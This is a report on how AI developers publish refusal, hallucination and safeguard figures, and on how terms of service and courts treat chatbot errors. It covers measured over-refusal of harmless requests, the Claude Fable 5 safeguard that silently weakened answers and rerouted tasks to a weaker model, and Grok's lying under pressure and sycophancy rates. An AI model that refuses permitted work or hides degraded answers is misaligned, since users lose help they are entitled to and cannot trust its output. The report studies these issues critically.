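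The day after launch, Fortune (2026) reported critics' argument that a tool should either do what the user asks or tell the user that it won't. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. It defended the measure by saying that its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that those terms wouldn't deter the people most willing to break them.

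The objection holds even though Anthropic's estimate, 0.03%, is small. A programmer who got a poor answer about training infrastructure couldn't have known whether Fable was bad at the subject or the restriction had weakened its answer. Outside testers couldn't have counted the affected answers or removed them from their scores, so Anthropic's estimate would have remained the only figure. The estimate was also an average, and engineers who build training systems would have run into the restriction far more often.

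Anthropic reversed course on 11 June, two days after launch. Requests about frontier AI development now fall back to an Opus model, as requests on other flagged subjects do, and app users see a notice. Anthropic revised the system card and listed the edits in a changelog at the front. The changelog includes the fact that the earlier safeguard worked differently, but omits the original paragraph that caused the trouble.

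The visible fallbacks also annoyed people. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes user reports of harmless requests setting off the safeguards and some sessions stopping in the middle of a task. Anthropic told reporters in June that it had started conservatively and was working to improve, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

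Even a visible fallback can be easy to miss. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the task. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a personal blog, paddo (2026) recalls that in July many users were convinced that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking firm then found that the model had not changed and that a classifier was sending its hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

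### Fewer false positives than at launch

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, after the US government imposed export controls over a jailbreak, and had restored it by 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that jailbreak "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). For how often the classifier blocks harmless requests, the company has mostly published comparisons with its own earlier safeguards rather than a percentage.

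The clearest of these came in August, when Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that an update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules on which content to allow, so that questions about symptoms or laboratory results would usually get through, while research with obvious dangerous uses, such as some virology, would not. If the cut had applied equally to questions like those Vals AI used, a refusal rate of nearly 100% would have dropped to about 15%. It probably didn't, since the update was aimed at everyday health and educational questions and Vals AI's were exam questions.

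When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, Axios reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity for some users. August's figure was also 85%, so Anthropic was probably restating that improvement. A second cut of that size would have left about 2% of the original fallbacks instead of 15%.

The September system card is less exact. Anthropic writes in the summary that the updated safeguards produce "fewer false positives" than Fable 5's did at launch, but writes "significantly fewer" in the cybersecurity chapter and "far fewer" under a chart. The text gives no rate for any of these claims. Anthropic does say that the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, and that they will keep blocking some harmless work out of caution.

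For the chart, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two older Claude models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as those fixing known flaws, and measured how many of them each product's safeguards would block. This is a good test because it comes much closer to what a security engineer wants to know than a set of written prompts does. Yet Anthropic gives the written-prompt result to two decimal places in a table, while readers must estimate the real-traffic result from the height of a bar.

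Anthropic's September card defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, when Fable 5 diverted an ordinary biology question in June, the classifier was arguably working as intended, because Anthropic had chosen to divert most biology questions. The student who asked would still call it an unnecessary refusal. The count of false positives can also change even if the classifier behaves the same way. If Anthropic decides to permit a kind of request that it used to block, every remaining block of that kind becomes a false positive. This will matter for as long as Anthropic sells the model with these restrictions, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) confirms that the newest version still has safeguards for both biology and cybersecurity.

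At the September launch, Anthropic published one figure for how much the safeguards reduced performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. As paddo reports, Anthropic attributed the gap to Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote to its benchmark table, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The safeguards probably affected far more than 5.1% of the tasks, because the gap counts only lost successes and a fallback model can complete some of the affected tasks anyway. For example, if Mythos 5.1 would finish 80% of the affected tasks and the fallback model 50%, a loss of 5.1 points would mean that the safeguards had affected 17% of the test.

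## How many other developers publish a number at all?

At least two other developers, Meta and xAI (which makes the Grok models), publish failure rates as plain percentages and print rivals' rates beside their own. They sometimes disclose more about a competitor than the competitor does. For example, Google publishes only the change in how often a new Gemini model refuses harmless requests, but Meta tested Gemini 3.1 Pro itself and published the rates.

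The figures come from xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

| Model and date of document | Errors and fabrications | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (August) | 1.7% "hallucination rate" on an internal test | 0.0% on cybersecurity tasks |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (July) | 23.4% calibration error, which is not an error rate | 4.8%, 5.7% and 16.5% on three tests |

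### Grok 4.6's hallucination rate

xAI gives each model questions that call for information, and a separate grader checks the response for unsupported or invented claims. Grok 4.6 had a hallucination rate of 1.7%, compared with 3.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.1% for GPT-5.5. xAI describes the rate as how often a model makes such claims "in a single response". The denominator is therefore presumably responses, and an answer with five inventions counts once. xAI ran the test through Grok Build, its coding agent, which has tools switched on by default. Grok could probably look things up, so its 1.7% isn't comparable with the results of closed-book tests.

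The previous model, Grok 4.5, did better, at 0.98%. xAI prints both figures in the same chart but mentions only Grok 4.6's in the text. Grok 4.6 also did worse than its predecessor on three other tests related to truthfulness: it answered fewer search questions correctly (81.6%, down from 85.3%), lied more often under pressure (1.90%, up from 0.67%) and gave in more often to users who were confidently wrong (0.04%, up from 0.01%). xAI doesn't comment on these worse results in the text. It does quote Grok 4.5's scores there for two programming tests, on which Grok 4.6 improved.

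Anyone who looks at the chart can see that the rate rose from 0.98% to 1.7%, but the rise might be noise. With 1,000 graded responses from each model, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With 5,000 from each, it almost never would. xAI doesn't say how many responses it graded, so readers can't tell whether the new model makes things up more often or the difference is due to chance.

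### Grok 4.6's refusals

The 0.0% refusal rate comes from HackerBench, xAI's internal set of cybersecurity tasks, which mixes harmless tasks with ones a model should refuse. Grok 4.6 refused none of the harmless ones. xAI ran this test with its production safeguards on, whereas Anthropic ran its September refusal test without production safeguards, so xAI's result is closer to what a customer would experience. This result also lacks a sample size. GPT-5.5 refused 1.1% of the harmless tasks. If that was a single refusal, there were about 90 harmless tasks, and refusing none of them is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 3%.

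xAI's main biology and chemistry test sets contain both dangerous and benign questions, but xAI reports only the share of dangerous ones that Grok refused, which was 100%. A model that refused every question would get the same score. Another test uses questions that xAI calls "non-malicious", although the answers could help someone make a biological weapon. Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of the most sensitive of these, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5, which someone who saw only the 0.0% would not expect. xAI may well be right to accept these refusals, but a vaccine researcher who asked one of the questions in good faith would still consider the refusal a failure.

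xAI promises in the card's introduction, "We never silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models." Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 with both practices two months earlier. A count of Fable's refusals can miss requests that a weaker model answered instead, a problem that a count of Grok's refusals won't have if xAI keeps its promise.

xAI is more exact about its competitors' refusals. In a footnote to a test built from its own engineers' work, it records that GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of 29 tasks and GPT-5.5 refused one. Two in 29 is 6.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 22%. That is a very uncertain estimate, but readers can see how uncertain it is because xAI gave the counts.

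Five days after publishing the card, xAI corrected the results of four tests, including HackerBench and the test of lying under pressure. It lists the corrections in a changelog but doesn't give the old figures.

### Meta's three refusal rates

Meta reports false refusals on three sets of harmless requests. The first, OR-Bench, is a public collection of prompts that sound harmful but aren't. The second contains chat questions about cybersecurity, and the third contains multi-step tasks for AI agents.

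| Harmless requests refused by | OR-Bench | Cybersecurity chat | Agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 4.8% | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.0 | 8.0% | 11.0% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.7% | 1.3% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.3% | 2.2% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 0.1% | 5.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 refused about one in thirty OR-Bench prompts and more than one in three of the agent tasks. The OR-Bench figure alone would mislead a company choosing a model to run its back office. The table also shows how much a ranking depends on the questions. Meta found that Opus refused harmless cybersecurity requests more often than GPT-5.5 did, while xAI, using its own tasks, found the reverse (0.0% for Opus and 1.1% for GPT-5.5).

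Muse Spark 1.1 refused 16.5% of the harmless agent tasks, or about one in six. Meta writes that it refuses fewer than "peer models such as GPT-5.5". That is accurate, and Claude also refused more, but Gemini refused only about a third as many as Muse Spark. Although Meta gives the full results in the same document, its choice of comparison makes Muse Spark's rate sound like a good result.

Meta labels these rates as results for the model without the guardrails it adds in its products, so a user of the Meta AI app could see more refusals than the table suggests. The report uses a separate name for the version with guardrails.

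Meta omits Claude's scores from several biology and chemistry tests "due to high refusal rates" but doesn't say how high the rates were. For a biologist comparing Claude with Meta's models, the refusal rates might matter more than the test scores.

### A calibration error in place of a fabrication rate

The "Hallucination & Calibration" section of Meta's report gives results only for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Meta gave each model questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and asked for a confidence score from 0% to 100% with every answer. A perfectly calibrated model would be right on 70% of the answers it gave with 70% confidence.

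The usual way to calculate the error is to group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, square the gaps, average them and take the square root. Muse Spark 1.1 had an error of 23.4 percentage points, compared with 50.3 for Muse Spark 1.0, 26.5 for Claude Opus 4.8, 44.2 for GPT-5.5 and 50.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta gives margins of error of about two points either way for these figures.

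Calibration is worth measuring because, as Meta argues, a well-calibrated model hedges or abstains when it is likely to be wrong, which tells users when not to trust it. But calibration error doesn't indicate how often a model is wrong. Suppose one model gets 10% of the questions right and states 10% confidence every time, while another gets 90% right and states 66% every time. The first has a calibration error of zero and the second an error of 24 points, though the first is wrong nine times as often. The 23.4% is therefore not a hallucination rate and can't be converted into one.

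The second measure in the section is the probability that a model gives a correct answer a higher confidence score than a wrong one. Guessing would produce 50%. Muse Spark 1.1 got 70.2% and Opus 71.4%. The two measures can rank models differently. Gemini had the largest calibration error, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than GPT-5.5's did (69.0% against 66.3%). Meta considers Gemini's problem easier to fix because a developer can rescale scores that are uniformly too high, whereas scores that barely separate right from wrong carry little information.

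Users rarely benefit directly from either result, because chatbots don't normally give a confidence score with their answers. Good calibration helps users only if the model also sounds unsure when its score would be low, and this test doesn't measure the wording of answers.

Elsewhere in the report, Meta shows that a developer can publish an unflattering rate from an artificial test and still prevent misunderstanding. Muse Spark 1.1 wrongly went along with users in 49.2% of cases in Meta's sycophancy test. Next to the figure, Meta explains that it built the cases to be difficult and that the rate doesn't show how often this happens in average conversations. OpenAI gave much the same warning about its hallucination test for GPT-6 Astra but left the percentages out of the text.

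### Late and missing reports

Meta's wording was more general when it launched its next models. On its launch page of 12 October, *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta promises "state-of-the-art performance" on personal and professional tasks. In the model card, Meta acknowledges inaccurate or biased responses, errors in multi-step reasoning and weak spatial understanding, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*. Meta also recommends that a person confirm any irreversible action. These limitations are more specific than Google's standing sentence about hallucinations, and users can follow the advice about irreversible actions.

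When Meta launched Muse Wonder, it said a full report with more safety evaluations would be available "soon". Meta had promised in April that such reports would cover evaluation results and "any limitations we're still working to address". Customers could start building on Muse Wonder before they could read this fuller account of its weaknesses. Developers often choose a model in the weeks after its launch, so a late report may come too late to inform their choice.

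Other companies have also released models before publishing their model or system cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said the March release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But people were already using the model, and its errors affected them. That July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Fortune). It published one in August.

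In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would publish a report on every significant new model, covering its limitations and safety tests. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and xAI were among 16 companies that committed to reporting their models' capabilities and limitations publicly. Neither pledge set a deadline, so the pledges did not rule out Google's argument about experimental releases. They also did not require a number, so a company could keep its promise by saying that its model may hallucinate.

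xAI has changed more than any other company here. Thirteen months after it released Grok 4 without a card, it published a 40-page one with a hallucination rate and the names of two competitors, one of which had a better result.

### Thirteen companies, 100 indicators

The broadest audit of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual project by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of a disclosure that would satisfy it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history, while xAI and the image-generator developer Midjourney each scored 14.

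The fall in the average overstates how much individual companies changed. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index and scored poorly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, and the other two were xAI and Midjourney. Without these four, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop. The researchers also rewrote the indicators and made several stricter. Some of the decline was real, however. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose, and Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

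The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit a report on themselves. The researchers compiled the information for the other six they scored, including Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. But cooperation doesn't fully explain the scores, because Anthropic didn't submit a report and still met nearly every indicator that OpenAI met, plus some that OpenAI didn't.

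Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can make a published error rate too low, because a model makes fewer mistakes on questions whose answers it saw in training.

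A company can score high without publishing a failure rate. Thirty-four of the 100 indicators concern the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and energy, and others cover usage policies and economic effects. IBM, which scored 95, is unusually open about its business, but a hospital can't infer from that score how often IBM's Granite model gets a drug interaction wrong. A company could also publish excellent error rates and still rank low because it won't discuss its training data.

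Among the 13 companies in the index, the five large American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. If so, an index will mainly push the worst performers to improve, and it can't have much effect on companies it leaves out, such as Microsoft.

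The results also go out of date quickly. The scored models include Grok 3, Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3 (Stanford CRFM, 2025), so xAI's score of 14 predates the Grok 4.6 card, and Meta's score predates the Muse Spark reports.

The much shorter model cards on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share a model, often lack details about limitations. *What's documented in AI?*, a 2024 study of about 32,000 cards by Liang, Rajani and colleagues, found that developers usually described how they had trained a model but seldom filled in the sections on limitations and evaluation. The *AI Transparency Atlas*, a later audit of 100 cards, found that developers often mentioned limitations but rarely gave details. The *AI Model Risk Catalog* found similar statements about risk repeated across 2,672 cards, which suggests that many developers copy them from other cards.

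Most such audits check whether a topic is present, which is easy to do for thousands of documents. Google's standing sentence that a model may hallucinate and xAI's chart of four models' rates would both pass that check. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to ask whether a test could contradict each statement. Another test could show that Grok 4.6's rate isn't 1.7%, but Google's sentence would be consistent with any result.

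## Do product pages, on-screen warnings and terms of service match the system cards?

ChatGPT is the easiest large chatbot to compare across its system card, launch page and terms of service. In May 2026 OpenAI published a system card and a launch page for a new default model within a day of each other, and its terms of use did not change.

### "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims"

OpenAI announced the model on 5 May in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), calling the new default "more dependable". It said GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance. It also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The announcement names the baseline and describes both test sets but gives no error rate for either model. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT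 more personal* (2026) repeated both percentages the same day.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes the missing rates in a chart. It covers three sets of prompts, and a grading model with web access checked the responses. OpenAI's "primary" set, which represents the fact-heavy conversations people have with ChatGPT, is the closest of the three to ordinary use, but the launch page has no figure for it. In the card, OpenAI repeats its usual warning that the values "do not reflect production prevalence". It left that warning off the launch page, where it described improvements in factuality "across the board".

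OpenAI's launch page illustrates "more accurate" with an example in which a user uploads some algebra and asks whether it looks right. GPT-5.5 Instant's response starts with confirmation that the solution is correct, then reverses this, identifies the mistake and solves the equation. The older model's response also identifies a problem but ends with the wrong conclusion that there is no solution. The new response is clearly better, but a user who read only its first line would wrongly believe the algebra was correct.

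Three months later OpenAI replaced the model and switched from counting claims, as the May figures did, to counting responses with at least one factual error. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the August launch page, reports that on financial, medical and legal prompts such responses were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol.

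The size of an improvement depends partly on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. An older OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, made for the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, gives both measures. The share of incorrect claims fell 26%, from 12.9% for GPT-4o to 9.6% for the version of GPT-5 that answered without extended reasoning. The share of responses with a major error fell 44%, from 20.6% to 11.6%. The second measure counts only major errors, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-5 also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9 against 6.8), and a shorter answer has fewer chances to include an error. So the rise from 52.5% in May to 62% in August is not evidence that the second update was the bigger one.

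The August launch page also understates the gap between the free and paid models, making them look nearly level. Luna became the default for people on the Free and Go plans, while Plus and Pro subscribers got Sol. OpenAI reports in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, that Sol cut factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets of prompts. Luna cut them by over 60% on the high-stakes set, the only one OpenAI advertised, but by roughly 30% on the other two. If GPT-5.5 Instant had made errors at a rate of 10% on the fact-heavy set, Luna's rate would be about 7% and Sol's about 4%, so free users would get around 75% more errors than subscribers.

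Mistakes about medicine, law and money do the most damage, so a company might reasonably put the high-stakes figure first. That wouldn't justify leaving out the other two sets, which one more sentence would have covered.

### Four documents about ChatGPT

OpenAI describes ChatGPT's accuracy differently to each audience. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) applies to individual users outside Europe. The privacy policy wording comes from ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies.

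| Document | Date | What OpenAI wrote about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | 1 January 2026 | Users should not rely on output as "a sole source of truth or factual information" |
| Privacy policy | 5 March 2026 | "you should not rely on the factual accuracy of output from our models" |
| System card, GPT-5.5 Instant | 4 May 2026 | Error rates on three difficult sets of prompts, in a chart |
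| Launch page, GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | "more dependable", with 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts |

The terms allow people to use ChatGPT as one source among several, but the privacy policy advises them not to rely on its facts at all. Someone who follows the privacy policy would have little reason to care whether the new model made half as many mistakes.

OpenAI's advertising and terms differ most on medicine, law and finance, the subjects on which it advertised its largest gains. In the terms, users agree not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice, and not to use output about a person to make medical, legal, financial or other important decisions about that person. Read literally, the second restriction would cover a parent who uses an answer to decide whether to take a feverish child to hospital. OpenAI can say without contradiction that the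 model has improved and that people still shouldn't depend on it, but it describes the improvement in an advertisement and the limits in a contract that far fewer people will read.

Of these documents, only the system card would let a user work out how often ChatGPT is wrong. The terms mention only that output may "in some situations" fail to reflect real people, places or facts. The same wording covered GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, although OpenAI reported that the second made about half as many false claims on the high-stakes prompts.

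The accuracy clause also doesn't cover over-refusal, even as a warning, because ChatGPT produces no inaccurate output when it declines a harmless question.

### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

AI Accountability Lab's *Terms of (Ab)Use* is the most systematic comparison of chatbot contracts, covering the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. All six providers disclaimed warranties, gave no assurance about accuracy, performance or stability, and made the user responsible for the output. They mentioned technical risks, but none described what its service was suitable for or gave users guidance on meeting the responsibilities it gave them. The terms were the same for free and paying customers.

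The relevant clauses can be hard to find. AI Accountability Lab counted seven documents in ChatGPT's terms, five in Copilot's and one in Le Chat's. The link to Copilot's terms led to a marketing page, and a link from Gemini's terms to more specific ones led back to the page where the researchers had started. OpenAI has kept adding documents to its terms. Under its *Service terms* (2026), which it updated on 13 November, those terms prevail if they conflict with the main agreement.

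Anthropic's documents differ most in precision. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports refusals of harmless prompts on claude.ai to two decimal places, with a margin of error, while Claude's terms contain no accuracy assurance. The terms also include an unusual penalty. AI Accountability Lab found that Anthropic could respond to a violation by degrading the service, as well as by suspending or ending it, and didn't explain what degrading meant. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on help with frontier AI development, which fits the word. A customer who had read the terms closely might have guessed that weaker answers were possible, but not on which subjects.

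Google's documents are the most consistent because they are vague in the same way. Google writes in its model cards that Gemini "may exhibit" hallucinations, and it makes no promise about accuracy in its terms of service.

Microsoft went furthest in the other direction. In its consumer terms, effective 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only" and that users shouldn't rely on it for important advice and should use it at their own risk. That description is hard to reconcile with other parts of the terms, which cover shopping through Copilot and "Actions", the tasks that Copilot carries out on a user's behalf and for which the user is solely responsible.

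People noticed the entertainment clause in spring 2026. It applies to the consumer Copilot app, but Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* pointed out that the terms exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version in Microsoft's office software, unless a particular app adopts them.

*Microsoft denies Copilot is only for entertainment purpose* (2026) reports that Microsoft told Windows Latest in April that Copilot was meant for all kinds of use. ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* reports that Microsoft also confirmed the wording needed updating. Briefly's *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'* gives the company's fuller explanation, which was that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing and that the next update would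 change it. The phrase may well have been old, but it was still in the October terms, six months before these statements. In the summary of changes at the top of those terms, Microsoft says that it had rewritten and reorganised them "to be clearer and simpler".

Copilot's terms also include the sentence "It can make mistakes", which is close to the usual warning under a chat box. The on-screen warning matters more than the contract in one respect, because users can see it while reading an answer. Italy's competition authority has treated such warnings as a consumer-protection matter. The on-screen warning is also less specific than the system cards, product pages or terms. It doesn't identify subjects on which mistakes are more likely, and a developer can leave it unchanged when it replaces the model.

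### What the clauses do in law

Lawyers write accuracy clauses for three legal purposes, none of which requires a failure rate, and not to inform users about a model.

Terms of service can exclude warranties, which are promises about quality. Courts often treat some of these promises, such as fitness for a particular purpose, as part of a sale even if the seller never made them. In its terms for users outside Europe, OpenAI provides ChatGPT "as is", disclaims these implied promises and does not warrant that the service will be accurate or free of errors.

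OpenAI's terms cap what a user can recover from a successful claim at $100 or the amount the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. For example, if a subscriber who had paid $20 a month for the past year lost $6,000 because ChatGPT misstated a filing deadline, they could recover at most $240. A free user could recover at most $100. The terms also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and they send most disputes to individual arbitration unless the user opts out within 30 days of opening an account.

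By accepting the terms, users also agree that output may be wrong and promise to check it, which makes it harder for those who didn't check to blame the company. Microsoft's consumer terms also require users to cover Microsoft's losses from claims that arise from their use of Copilot. OpenAI requires only businesses to cover such losses.

All of this depends on what local law allows. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* repeats the accuracy clause almost word for word, but it also promises consumers "reasonable skill and care", acknowledges their legal guarantee and lets them sue in their local courts. The $100 cap applies only to business use. These terms don't fit AI Accountability Lab's finding that every provider except Google offered its service "as is", so the researchers may have read an earlier version. Consumers in Europe and the US therefore get nearly the same description of ChatGPT's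 reliability but very different remedies if it fails them.

Terms of service bind only the people who accept them. If ChatGPT falsely tells one person that another is a criminal, the second person may never have accepted OpenAI's terms. In that case, OpenAI can't use its liability cap against them, but it can still argue that its warnings changed how the first person understood the answer.

### Walters v. OpenAI

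OpenAI made that argument successfully in Georgia, in a case described in Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was looking into a lawsuit that a gun-rights group had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. When he then gave it a link to the document, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links. After he tried several more times, it produced a summary that falsely described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl confirmed within an hour and a half that the summary was false, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

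The court ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025 on three grounds, and warnings mattered to two of them. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had replied that it couldn't read the link, OpenAI had warned users repeatedly about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes produced "flat-out fictional responses". The court also found no evidence of negligence, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. The third ground was that Walters admitted he had suffered no damage.

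In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters had objected to the idea that "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" could be enough for OpenAI to escape liability. He compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The comparison works well for a reader who believes the gossip, but less well for Riehl, who didn't.

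That is also the main reason not to apply the ruling too broadly. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, considers the case so weak that it offers only limited guidance. Walters hadn't challenged OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to avoid such errors industry-leading. Goldman also notes that if disclaimers alone can defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind can't succeed. A jury might decide differently if the reader had been an employer who had never used a chatbot and withdrew a job offer because of the answer.

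The court rejected Walters's claim that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew to be prone to errors, because on that view no developer could offer a language model, however careful it was. A cautious lawyer might advise against publishing a failure rate, because it proves that the company knew its product would make mistakes. If other courts agree with the ruling, though, a company loses little by adding a failure rate to a warning it already gives. The rate could still hurt the company in other ways, for example if it were much worse than a competitor's.

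報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five disputes over false statements by chatbots, found no report of an appeal in the Walters case as of mid-November 2026.

### Courts that gave warnings less weight

A court in Munich, however, held Google responsible for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* recounts that Google's summary had confused some publishers with other companies suspected of fraud. Google argued that users know better than to trust AI blindly and can check for themselves, but the court rejected this and ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the ruling as the accountability that AI needs, and quote the court's view that the summaries are "above all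 an expression of Google's business activities". According to ASIS International, the court also found that a notice telling users to verify the information was not enough to protect the company. Google is contesting the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

Differences in the facts and remedies help reconcile the Munich and Georgia decisions. In Georgia, the only known reader was a sceptical journalist who had pressed a chatbot to do something it had said it couldn't do. In Munich, the false statement appeared at the top of a page that anyone searching for the publishers might see, and the court treated it as Google's own statement. Walters, the Georgia plaintiff, had sued for defamation and had to show fault, while the Munich publishers obtained an injunction.

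A German appeal court had already applied similar reasoning to a company that merely used a chatbot. Eckert (2026), in *When AI chatbots lie, companies are liable*, explains that the chatbot on a cosmetic surgery clinic's website told people that the two managing directors held specialist titles they didn't have. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop, though the judgment was not yet final. The court rejected the clinic's defence that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) notes that a 2024 Canadian decision took a similar view.

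Under the Hamm ruling, a business is responsible to its customers for what its chatbot tells them, but developers typically promise the business nothing about accuracy in their terms. Singapore Law Watch's *Chatbot glitches*, an opinion piece, advises companies in this position that standard terms are no longer enough and that they should state the technology's known limits clearly and prominently. A clinic would struggle to state those limits precisely if the developer advertises only that its new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one.

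Two American cases could test warnings harder than Walters did. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a claim that Google's chatbot had falsely linked him to sexual assault, among other things. The judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided only that the case could continue, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported. In the other case, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric says an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, so it may not face the lack of damage that helped defeat Walters's claim. In January a federal court sent the case back to a state court because Google had missed a deadline, without considering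 the AI Overview itself, as 報新聞 explains.

Unlike the other two plaintiffs, a Florida pastor is suing over advice he took himself. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his claim that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI can point to the sentence about professional advice in its terms of service, while the pastor's lawyers could point to launch pages that promote ChatGPT's growing accuracy on medical questions.

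### One warning for every model

Critics of the standard warnings argue that "can make mistakes", like Google's sentence about hallucinations, is true of every model, so it can't help anyone choose between two products or decide whether a particular answer needs checking. The most cautious reading is to check everything, which would defeat the purpose of asking. Experimenters have studied whether such warnings change behaviour, but even a user who obeyed them would not learn which answers most need checking.

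Developers can reply that no single rate fits every use. A model that rarely gets the boiling point of water wrong may often make mistakes about case law. Its reliability also depends on the reasoning setting and whether it searches the web. If a 3% error rate appeared under the chat box, many people would take it as the chance that the answer they were reading was wrong, but it would be too high for the boiling point question and possibly far too low for the legal one. The figure would also go out of date. OpenAI's August card lists separate May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant, which was the default model for only three months.

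The reply is a persuasive argument against putting one number under the chat box, but a much weaker one against publishing several numbers where ordinary users will find them. OpenAI already measures errors separately on fact-heavy conversations, on user-flagged ones, and on medical, legal and financial prompts, and it advertised "52.5% fewer" errors on the last of these. Readers who can understand that figure can probably understand the two rates behind it, provided that OpenAI prints its caveat about difficult prompts beside them.

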